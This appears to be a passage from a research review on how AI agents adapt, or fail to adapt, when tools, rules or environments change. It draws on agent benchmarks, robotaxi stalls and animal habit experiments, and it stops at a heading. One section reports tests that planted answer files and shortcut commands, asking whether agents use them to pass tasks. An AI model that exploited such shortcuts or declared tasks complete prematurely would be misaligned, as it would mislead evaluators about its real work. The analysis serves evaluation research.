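Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested reliance on names more sharply by keeping a tool's familiar name but rewriting its description to forbid using the tool. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 50.4 points of accuracy on this test after 800 steps of training on demonstrations. A version trained by reinforcement learning did better. Both versions did badly when the documentation reversed the order in which two tools had to run, often following the order from their training.

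Lv and colleagues also score repetition directly. If an agent makes *n* invalid attempts with a tool that has stopped working, its score is *e*^−(*n* − 1). The score is 1 after one failed attempt, 0.37 after two and 0.14 after three. Unlike the adaptation gap, this score doesn't penalise an agent for trying something new and failing. But it would wrongly penalise an agent for retrying during a temporary fault, when retrying is the right response. Tian and colleagues found that agents most often reacted to a failed call by trying the same tool again, and that models that did so more often weren't consistently better or worse.

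Findings are less consistent for changes to what a tool returns. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), with 15,456 altered tasks, reports the sharpest falls in performance when tool outputs change. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, changed outputs were the easiest problem, with an average accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 26.0% when a tool received the agent's request in garbled form. Tian and colleagues changed only the form of a correct output, for example by adding a unit. This may explain the difference, because an agent can still read a correct value in an odd format but will find it much harder to notice a wrong value in the usual format.

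*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares such silent failures with open ones. Its agents answer questions about a shop's records by searching among 1,665 tools, some of which the researchers blocked. A blocked tool could return an error message or, with no warning, a nonsense value such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. The models compared were least accurate when the failures were silent. The UTF-16 logs pose the same difficulty, because nothing marks a count of zero as an error.

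Blocking more tools lowered accuracy further. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of questions with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest available. Part of this fall is unrelated to adapting, because longer routes need more correct steps, and accuracy fell with length even with nothing blocked. To isolate adaptation, the researchers would need to compare these agents with others that had only ever had the long route, or that knew from the start which tools were blocked.

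## Changes and unexpected information during a task

AGNI makes its changes before the agent's first command, so an agent that inspects everything at the start could find them. A change halfway through the task is harder to catch. By then the agent has gathered evidence for its plan, which was correct when gathered. To adapt, it has to recheck something it had good reason to treat as settled.

### When a plan stops working halfway

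*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks of this kind for language-model agents. Each runs in a small simulated world with at least one trigger, which causes an effect when a condition is met. In one task, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. If the vehicle is already on its way when the agent looks up the clinic's opening hours, the clinic closes early that day.

The researchers check that a trigger matters by having one model write a plan for the undisturbed world and another carry it out in the changing one. They keep the task only if the trigger fires on schedule and the plan fails. In 30 tasks, no plan can succeed after the change, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the user.

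The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 35.39% of the tasks, including 41.78% of the easy ones, 23.73% of the hard ones and 52.22% of the impossible ones. When the researchers removed the triggers, all four models they compared did better and their ranking changed, so the triggers account for some of the failures.

The scores may still make adapting look harder than it is. The automatic check confirms only that the old plan fails, whereas AGNI also requires that a new solution pass. Three people reviewed the final tasks, but the insulin example, which Hui and colleagues publish to illustrate the process, contradicts itself. Its goal is delivery before 8:00, when the clinic opens, but the grading checklist allows delivery until 10:00. The simulated user says the clinic closes at 10:00, but in the software it closes at noon. If the final tasks contain similar faults, those faults account for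 some of the agents' failures.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found that agents often act on outdated information, calling the same tools with similar inputs instead of checking what has changed. In their example, an agent asked for an irrigation schedule, got a "not found" error, and then guessed more than 20 other names for it. The example is slightly odd because the schedule seems never to have existed, so the agent's assumption was wrong from the start rather than outdated.

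Agents also stop without checking the result. One agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine when the refrigeration at its warehouse failed. It found 320 doses at a second warehouse, dispatched them and declared the task complete, although a third warehouse held another 200. The agent dropped its first plan at once, so it wasn't rigid, but it treated the order as complete because the dispatch had succeeded.

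In other cases, the environment changes and the agent treats the resulting error as a local fault. One agent had to book a trip from Shanghai to Paris with a stop in Amsterdam. During the booking, a new rule took effect that required this passenger to hold a transit visa for Amsterdam. The booking tool returned an error stating that the passenger was ineligible for this routing. The agent assumed the format was wrong and retried with the passenger number in two other formats, then without the hyphen in the flight number. Next it found that the flight was still available, inferred from this that the error had been temporary, and resubmitted the original booking. Finally it chose a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied, and the task failed.

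Hui and colleagues write that the agent should have connected outside the Schengen area, for instance in Istanbul or Doha. That is debatable, because the instruction asked for Amsterdam and because Paris is also in the Schengen area. But the four retries made little sense either way, since the error message concerned the routing. A count of repeated actions would miss the switch to Frankfurt, which was a real change of plan but based on a wrong diagnosis. Every model did badly on tasks with route restrictions, although there are only 17 of them.

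### Rules that change without notice

In the flight case, an error message marked the change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents no such clue. In one example, an agent must decide how strongly to respond to a series of security alerts, on a four-step scale. Each alert comes with eight numbers, and a hidden rule uses some of them to determine the best response. Before each batch of eight alerts, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each response would score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh of 12 batches, the software changes the rule by replacing one of the numbers it uses with another and reversing the effect of a different one. Nobody tells the agent, so it has to infer the change from falling scores or new tests.

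The main measure, *calibrated accuracy*, corrects for lucky guesses. Each choice earns between 0, for the worst response, and 1, for the best. If *p* is the agent's average and *b* is the average for random choices, then

calibrated accuracy = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

An agent that averages 0.7 where random choices average 0.4 therefore scores 50%. The table shows the five best of eight models. "Change recognition" measures how well an agent's reports captured what had changed, and "repeated tests" counts the old test cases that the agent retried after the change.

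| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Tests per episode | Repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 | 0.7 |

In the first batch after the change, the six models that had learned something useful lost 26.9 points on average. Much of that loss is hard to avoid, because an agent has little reason to suspect a change until its scores drop. Scores in the last two batches are better evidence of how well the models adapted, and all six were still 6.9–19.2 points below their earlier level.

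Wang and colleagues also asked each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. The two reports were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. An identical report doesn't prove that the agent saw evidence of the change and dismissed it. GPT-6 Luna ran few tests, so it may never have learned that the replaced number mattered. It also hardly ever repeated a test, and repeating tests is the most direct way to find out that a rule has changed. Within each model, episodes with more repeated tests tended to end with better reports of the change.

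When Wang and colleagues required agents to test before every batch, the agents ran an average of 53.8 tests per episode instead of 33.9, but their calibrated accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The researchers suspect that the agents chose uninformative tests, though they didn't measure this directly. Most models improved when past cases stayed in view, but Qwen3.8-27B tested much less and got worse, possibly because it trusted cases from before the change.

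The agents' main difficulty on this benchmark was learning the rule in the first place, not adapting when it changed. Calibrated accuracy was only 6.2 points higher on average when the rule never changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored about the same either way. These figures cover whole episodes, and only about half the batches come after the change, so the effect on those batches is probably about twice as large. That would still explain less than half of the shortfall.

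The same difficulty affects *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026), in which agents had to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, seeing only the 5 × 5 squares around them. Every 25 steps, the game could change how reliably actions worked. Every 50 steps it moved the agent to a fixed landmark, and every 100 steps it altered the agent's abilities, for example by making movement less reliable. GPT-5.2 won 48% of 50 games on a 6 × 6 grid and 26% on a 10 × 10 grid. Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%.

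The stronger models paid for extra information mostly in the first few steps and seldom later. This may mean they failed to recheck after changes, but they also saw the nearby squares for free at every step. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models' winning games lasted 23–43 steps on average, so a typical win came before the game first moved the player. The success rates therefore depend heavily on exploring with a limited view. Some disruptions even helped. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the map, but that result rests on only five games.

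### Solutions left in plain sight

Unexpected information can also offer a shortcut. Engländer and colleagues placed complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software projects, they put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use typed commands to do everyday chores such as sending messages, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

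| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models, and opening the file counts as using it. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, passed 44.5% of the original Terminal-Bench tasks and 55.9% with solutions planted. If it had followed every solution it saw, it would have passed at least 81%. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, a model may have "seen" a solution only as a file name in a list. The AppWorld result is more striking because the help text stated what the command did.

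But the agents' low rate of using the solutions may be a sign of good conduct. A student who finds an answer key and doesn't open it is behaving well, and many developers would want an agent to do the same.

Engländer and colleagues looked for signs of such restraint. For two of the models, they took the runs in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, and had a language model classify what the agent wrote over the next three turns. It found no agent that suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, the agent preferred its own approach in 2–5% of these runs and never mentioned the solution in 50–76%. On SWE-Bench, it never mentioned the solution in over 96%. This evidence is incomplete because no category covered agents that regarded the solution as cheating, and an agent may not write down all its reasons.

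Other results count more heavily against the objection. When the solution was in a file called `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, about as often as it used `solution.sh`. Opening a README is ordinary practice, so scruples about cheating can't explain why the rate wasn't higher. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased use of `solution.sh` from 11% to 37%, and a message prompting the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised it to 53%. An agent abstaining on principle would have no obvious reason to abstain less after thinking for longer.

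So inattention probably explains most of the unused solutions, at least for these models. A high rate of use isn't necessarily the right goal, because in many settings the best response would be to tell the user about the file and ask whether to use it. An agent that never mentions the file fails by that standard too. Ignoring a shortcut is also not always rigidity as defined here, because the agent's own plan may still work. But gpt-oss-120b's own plans often didn't work, since it failed more than half of the original tasks.

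Engländer and colleagues say these agents lack *environmental curiosity*. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions in order to learn from them, and retain what they learn. An agent could open `solution.sh` without doing any of this. The planted solutions therefore test the more modest ability to follow up unexpected information.

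### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best models improved very quickly during 2026 at learning unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent must work out both the rules and the goal. Every leading model tested when the benchmark launched scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. By then, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%.

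Part of the rise comes from better memory between turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own. In one maze game, where it could also write programs, it built a route finder, extended it to handle guards and moving patrols, and wrote a tool to compare its predictions with what it observed.

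These results show that at least some language-model agents can build and use a model of a new environment. Like the ScrambleToolBench results, they don't show how readily an agent abandons a procedure that used to work. ARC Prize also describes the games' mechanics as deterministic and closed-ended. A reversed rule would make part of an agent's model false, which doesn't happen when the agent only has to add patrols to its model of a maze.

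Scores on the two kinds of test can also differ a lot. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.00% on ARC-AGI-3 and 67.3% on AdaExploreBench, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26% and 52.9%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and AdaExploreBench gives agents more help, including descriptions of the possible types of rule. A cleaner comparison would be to let an agent solve several levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game and then reverse one of the rules. An agent that kept comparing its predictions with its observations, as Astra did in the maze, would have a good chance of noticing the change.

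### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

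Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited too long for a reply. According to Waymo's filing with the California regulator, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

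The cars responded to the dark traffic lights, but the confirmation procedure relied on someone answering quickly. The cars kept asking and waiting when quick answers stopped coming, which fits the definition of a scripted procedure. However, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the cars as programmed to make these requests, and Waymo calls them a protocol that it established. The case is therefore evidence about a rule that engineers chose, not evidence that training produces rigid behaviour. A learned component may have influenced when a car asked for help, but we can't tell from Waymo's account.

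Waiting for confirmation may also have been sensible for each car on its own, but it caused trouble because hundreds of cars depended on the same staff. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Like AGNI's disclosure notes, this information supplies missing context from outside.

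A single case like this can show that a procedure that worked in small outages may fail in a large one, but not how often that happens or how many of the stops the confirmation rule caused. Dividing 1,600 stops by 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because ordinary congestion may have caused some stops and one car could stop several times. Waymo could isolate the rule's effect by replaying the outage in a simulator with and without the confirmation checks.

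## Tests adapted from research on animals and people

Researchers tested insects, rats and people for rigid behaviour long before artificial agents existed. They changed something that an established routine depended on and watched whether the animal or person adjusted. These experiments work on machines with few changes, but the interpretations are harder to transfer. When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, decades of research on rat brains help to explain why. A language model that keeps calling a useless tool may do so for reasons that don't apply to rats, such as having descriptions of the experiment in its training data.

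### The wasp and the cricket

The most famous example of an animal following a scripted procedure is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes inside as if to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised it as an example of mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

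Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its sources. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did report forty repeats in 1879. A few lines later, he described another colony of the same species, where the wasps went through the routine a few times and then dragged the cricket straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American species that hunts grasshoppers, and their wasp abandoned the inspection within seven repeats on each of three days. Wooldridge's apparent source, a popular biology book from 1931, gives the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left it out, and most of the philosophers and cognitive scientists who retold the story accepted his version without question. Two authors who knew of the Peckhams' result still used the story as an illustration in 2007.

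In the largest test Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, so the loop does occur, but ten broke it by taking the prey straight in at some point. Another five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Repeating the inspection may also be sensible. Brockmann thought it almost certainly helps the wasp, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if she pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some related wasps turn round inside the burrow, so the "inspection" also puts them in position to grab the prey. Repeating an action is rigid only if the change called for a different one, and it isn't obvious that moving the cricket does. Rigidity in one routine also doesn't imply rigidity in others. Gerard Baerends got one species to repeat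 this step up to twenty times, but the same species kept track of several nests at once and, after a single visit to a nest, adjusted how many caterpillars it brought there.

A video of a robot closing its gripper on empty air can mislead in the same way. It shows that the failure happens, but an engineer also needs to know how many attempts went differently and whether the robot had a better option. Zhou and colleagues' demonstration with the missing bottle has this weakness. Testing more copies of the same robot policy wouldn't help much, because their weights are identical. The tests need to use different scenes, starting positions and separately trained policies.

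### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if an animal performs it for the outcome it expects, and a habit if a familiar situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. The two look identical as long as the outcome is worth having. *Outcome devaluation* distinguishes them by making the outcome worthless after training and checking whether the animal still performs the action.

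In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed the lever less than the control group did. Because both groups had acquired an aversion, sickness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

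The lever produced no food during the main test, so a rat could adjust its pressing only by combining what it already knew about which food the lever had produced and that food's present value. If the lever had delivered the food, the unpleasant result would have discouraged pressing even in a rat acting purely from habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports this pattern. Without food, rats with an aversion pressed as often as other rats, although they visited the food tray less, which showed that the aversion had worked. Once the lever delivered the food again, the rats in the saline comparison group pressed less.

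The amount of training can affect whether behavior changes when a reward loses its value. Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less for devalued food after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, as Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) recount in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. The effect is less dependable in people. One study found it in adults, but five later attempts to produce habits by overtraining failed.

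Having a choice during training seems to matter too. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch two pictures, each of which started clips from a different cartoon. They then made one cartoon less appealing by showing its clips five times. Children who had always had a choice between the pictures now favoured the other cartoon. Children who had seen only one picture at a time showed no such preference, although both groups had earned about the same number of clips. So two agents with the same amount of practice could give different results because their practice was arranged differently.

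Continuing to respond for a reward that has lost its value is weak evidence of habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that this evidence is a null result, since the loss of value had no detectable effect on responding. An animal could also show no effect because it was confused, had never learned which action earned which food, or was trying things out because the food had stopped. Group averages can also mislead. In one human study they discuss, about two thirds of participants responded almost equally for both rewards, yet the whole group showed a significant preference for the one that still had value.

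If an agent can choose between two rewarded actions, researchers can score the result with the index in *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*:

devaluation index = (*V* − *D*) / (*V* + *D*)

*V* is the number of responses for the reward that still has value, and *D* is the number for the devalued one. An agent with *V* = 45 and *D* = 15 scores 30/60, or 0.5. An agent that ignores the devaluation scores about 0.

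### Making an action unnecessary

*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as attractive as before but delivers it whether or not the animal acts. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how far an outcome depends on an action:

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action)

In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, a rat's first press in any one-second period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, so Δ*P* was 0.05. The researchers then gave every second without a press the same chance of producing a pellet. This reduced Δ*P* to zero, so pressing no longer gained the rat anything.

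Free pellets might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up, so the control sessions used free pellets of a different kind from those the lever produced. These were just as filling, but the rat still had to press the lever to get the kind it produced. *Controlling one's world* uses the same control with primates working for juice. An animal that presses because of what the lever produces should slow down more when the free reward matches the earned one.

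The animal receives rewards throughout this training, so it can adjust by trial and error. A later test without rewards shows what it has retained. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, researchers used a drug to interfere with a brain pathway. The treated rats adapted as well as untreated rats while food kept arriving. When the researchers withheld food and offered both actions, only the untreated rats still distinguished between the two actions.

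Asking subjects about a contingency can also give a different result from watching their behaviour. As its title indicates, the study of obsessive-compulsive disorder found that people's actions did not always match their knowledge of the contingency. A language-model agent might likewise explain correctly that a tool call is unnecessary and make the call anyway, so researchers should measure both its explanations and its behaviour.

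### Running these tests on artificial agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a version of outcome devaluation for AI agents. Two identical copies of an agent learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. In the final test, the agent acts without feedback.

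Suppose a robot earns a point for fetching either a cup through the left door or a bowl through the right one. The experimenter hands it several cups, awards no points for them, and then lets it choose a door. Each trial ends at the doorway, so the robot learns nothing about the rewards from its choice. A robot that plans with a map showing where the cups are should now turn right. A robot that stores only a value for each turn will keep going left if it did so before, because its value for turning left is out of date. If the robot's weights are fixed and nothing it observes reveals the cup's new value, going left shows only that it lacked this information.

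An agent can pass this test without a full model of its environment. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Navigation through the complex world* that an agent using the successor representation can adapt quickly to simple devaluation. To distinguish such an agent from a planner, the experimenter could also make the left door lead somewhere else.

A contingency degradation test could give a language-model agent a tool for requesting delivery reports. At first, a request produces a report 30% of the time, and no report arrives without a request. Later, reports also arrive in 30% of the turns without a request. In a control condition, the unrequested reports are of a different kind. Each request must have a drawback, such as using up one of a limited number of turns. Pressing a lever takes effort for a rat, but an agent has no reason to stop making requests if they are unlimited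 and have no drawback.

Few results from artificial agents exist so far. Schulz and Scheuber designed a devaluation experiment but say it has not been run. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* used a similar procedure on a simulated learner, changing the value of food from 1 to −1 after training, but the aim was to check a theory of animal behaviour. In a 2023 study now mainly of historical interest, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a choice task in text and found signs that it planned using a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

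Schulz and Scheuber also describe an experiment in which Schulz trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This shows that whether rewards depend on an agent's actions can affect its later learning, but the experiment didn't test whether either copy would stop an action that had become useless.

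### Why the interpretation doesn't carry over

Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text that describes many classic experiments and their results. Schulz and Scheuber show how this can mislead. In an earlier study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score, and the predictions matched the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have continued a familiar kind of text without entering any anxiety-like state. Likewise, a model that reads about long training followed by devaluation might keep responding because its training text describes habits that way.

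In rodents, researchers can also link the behaviour to separate brain circuits. According to Watson and colleagues, disabling one part of a region called the dorsal striatum makes habitual actions goal-directed again, while disabling another part makes goal-directed actions habitual. The equivalent experiment on a neural network would switch off the pathway from cue to response, but Schulz and Scheuber note that current networks rarely have parts that can be separated like this. A devaluation test on a machine can therefore show that an agent kept working for a worthless outcome, which is enough to measure rigidity as defined here, but not that the agent has a habit of the kind found in rats.

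### Tools that silently stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to language-model agents, using tools in place of cards. In the original test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning.

Each agent arranged meetings over a session of up to 90 turns. To find a free time, it could call any of 15 tools, divided into groups A, B and C. The tools took the same inputs and did the same job under different names, but only one group worked at a time. The others returned only a failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25.

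Ye then saved the session and continued it in three branches. Group A worked again in the first, group C worked for the first time in the second, and group B kept working in the third, which was the control. The branches shared their first 40 turns, so Ye could compare what the same agent did with and without a change. Ye split each of the two changed branches again in a similar way 25 turns later, and ran the whole procedure 16 times for each of four models.

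For each period after a change, or after the corresponding point in the control, Ye calculated the share *s* of the agent's calls to the three groups that went to the working one. *Set-shifting accuracy* is the product of these shares:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_K

An agent that sends 52% of its calls to the working group in each of two periods has a Φ of 0.52 × 0.52, or 0.27. GPT-5.5's average Φ was also 0.27 when group A started working again, yet it completed the task on every turn in that last period. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools it needs and does nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without permission. Because failed calls don't count against it, an agent that tries one tool from A and one from B on every turn would complete every task while A or B works, but its Φ would be only 0.25 after two periods.

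The table gives Φ for each branch after turn 40. The last column shows, for periods in which a model used the groups, how often it called the same combination of them on every turn.

| Model | Φ, B keeps working | Φ, A works again | Φ, C works for the first time | Turns completed with C | Periods with a single routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 87% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 66% | 50% |
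| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 39% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 60% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 after the change and almost the same in the control, where nothing changed. Its score was low in both cases because it habitually called tools from more than one group, so the 0.27 is not evidence that it failed to adapt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy, by contrast, was half as high when A replaced B as when B kept working.

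Ye uses the single-routine rate to measure rigidity, but a single routine isn't always a fault, since an agent that keeps calling only the working group also has one. The rate is more informative alongside the completion figures. The three models that usually kept to one routine completed only 39–66% of turns when C was the working group, so their routines often left out C.

An agent also can't be stuck on B unless it first settled on B, so Ye checked whether at least 80% of an agent's calls went to B in the last five turns before the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed this check in 12 of 16 runs. When C replaced B in those runs, the model favoured B in every turn where it missed C, as a stuck agent would. MiMo-V2.5 passed in only two runs. Its main difficulty was settling on any choice, so most of its failures don't show that it was stuck on an old one.

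In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed with group A through both changes. At turn 41, it noted that every call had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did the same for the rest of the period, changing only the names and dates.

### What an instruction to switch changed

Ye also ran the test eight times per model with an added instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently, switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn. GPT-5.5's average Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86, a score that corresponds to about 95% of calls reaching the working group in each of three periods. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32, and MiMo-V2.5's from 0.13 to 0.15.

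The instruction describes exactly the behaviour that Φ rewards, whereas AGNI's disclosure notes describe what has changed but not how to respond. GPT-5.5's improvement shows it could switch cleanly when told to, but doesn't mean it had been failing at its task before. The two weaker models evidently needed more than a description of the strategy.

Calling several groups can be a reasonable precaution when any of them might fail. It also takes time and uses up limited calls, but the test didn't penalise that. The number of groups GPT-5.5 called also depended partly on how the tools were described. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, it used all five per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when they were presented as rival providers.

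Clearer error messages made little difference in a small follow-up. When failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's Φ on one path went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's also barely changed. With only four or five runs per model, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that uninformative errors weren't the only obstacle.

The models may have recognised a famous psychological test. Ye searched the written reasoning of two of them for explicit references to a test, benchmark or experiment. None of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 35,095 passages contained one, and 37 of MiMo-V2.5's 44,240 did. A model could still recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

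### When persistence counts as a strength

Repetition made the wasp look mindless, but the same behaviour can look like determination. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from the psychologists' sense, which concerns whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. Their main measure is:

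goal-directedness = (*R*_agent − *R*_random) / (*R*_full − *R*_random)

*R*_agent is the agent's average result, *R*_random is the result of acting at random, and *R*_full is the result the agent could achieve by fully using its abilities. Suppose random stacking produces a tower 15 centimetres high, and an agent's measuring skill should let it build one 18 centimetres high. If the agent's tower is 17 centimetres high, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

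The researchers estimated what an agent could do by testing each skill separately. In tests run in March and April 2025, the models took fewer measurements of blocks when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

The falling-tower test measures persistence directly. An agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height. The agent can then rebuild it or give up, and the researchers treat rebuilding as a sign of goal-directedness. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order as on the main measure.

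A related test counts how many times an agent measures a block before giving its estimate. Each measurement contains random error, so repeating it improves the estimate, but by less each time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so this test can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. Weaker models sometimes got stuck, and the researchers reported medians to limit the effect.

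The falling-tower test may have the same problem, since an agent could rebuild only because its recent history is full of stacking commands. Researchers could check this by devaluing the outcome, for instance by telling the agent after the collapse that the tower's height no longer counts. In the measuring test, they could tell the agent that the ruler is now exact. An agent that repeats measurements to reduce error should then stop after one, while an agent stuck in a loop would probably keep measuring.

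## What the inside of a network reveals

Lu and colleagues' proof implies that researchers can't tell from an agent's failure on a set of goals whether it has a false model or uses a correct one badly. They can sometimes tell by looking inside the network, because they can record every number it computes, change some of them, and run it again from the same point.

### Reading information and changing it

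As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Probing* tests whether those numbers carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a door is locked. Researchers record the activations in thousands of situations, label each situation "locked" or "unlocked", and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

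*w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. A positive result means "locked". If the probe is right about situations it never saw in training, the activations carry the information. The probe might be working out the answer for itself, so researchers usually compare it with a probe that receives the raw input or the activations of an untrained network.

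An internal state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printing works had in stock, though nobody uses the map for that. Yetman lists four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A successful probe establishes only the first condition.

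An *intervention* changes the activations and leaves the input alone. Suppose researchers edit a robot's network so that its activations indicate a locked door while the camera image stays the same. If the robot now heads for the second door, its network uses that information. Any large disturbance might change what a robot does, so a good experiment also includes random edits of the same size. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have edited the wrong layer or missed a second copy of the information.

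### A model trained on taxi rides

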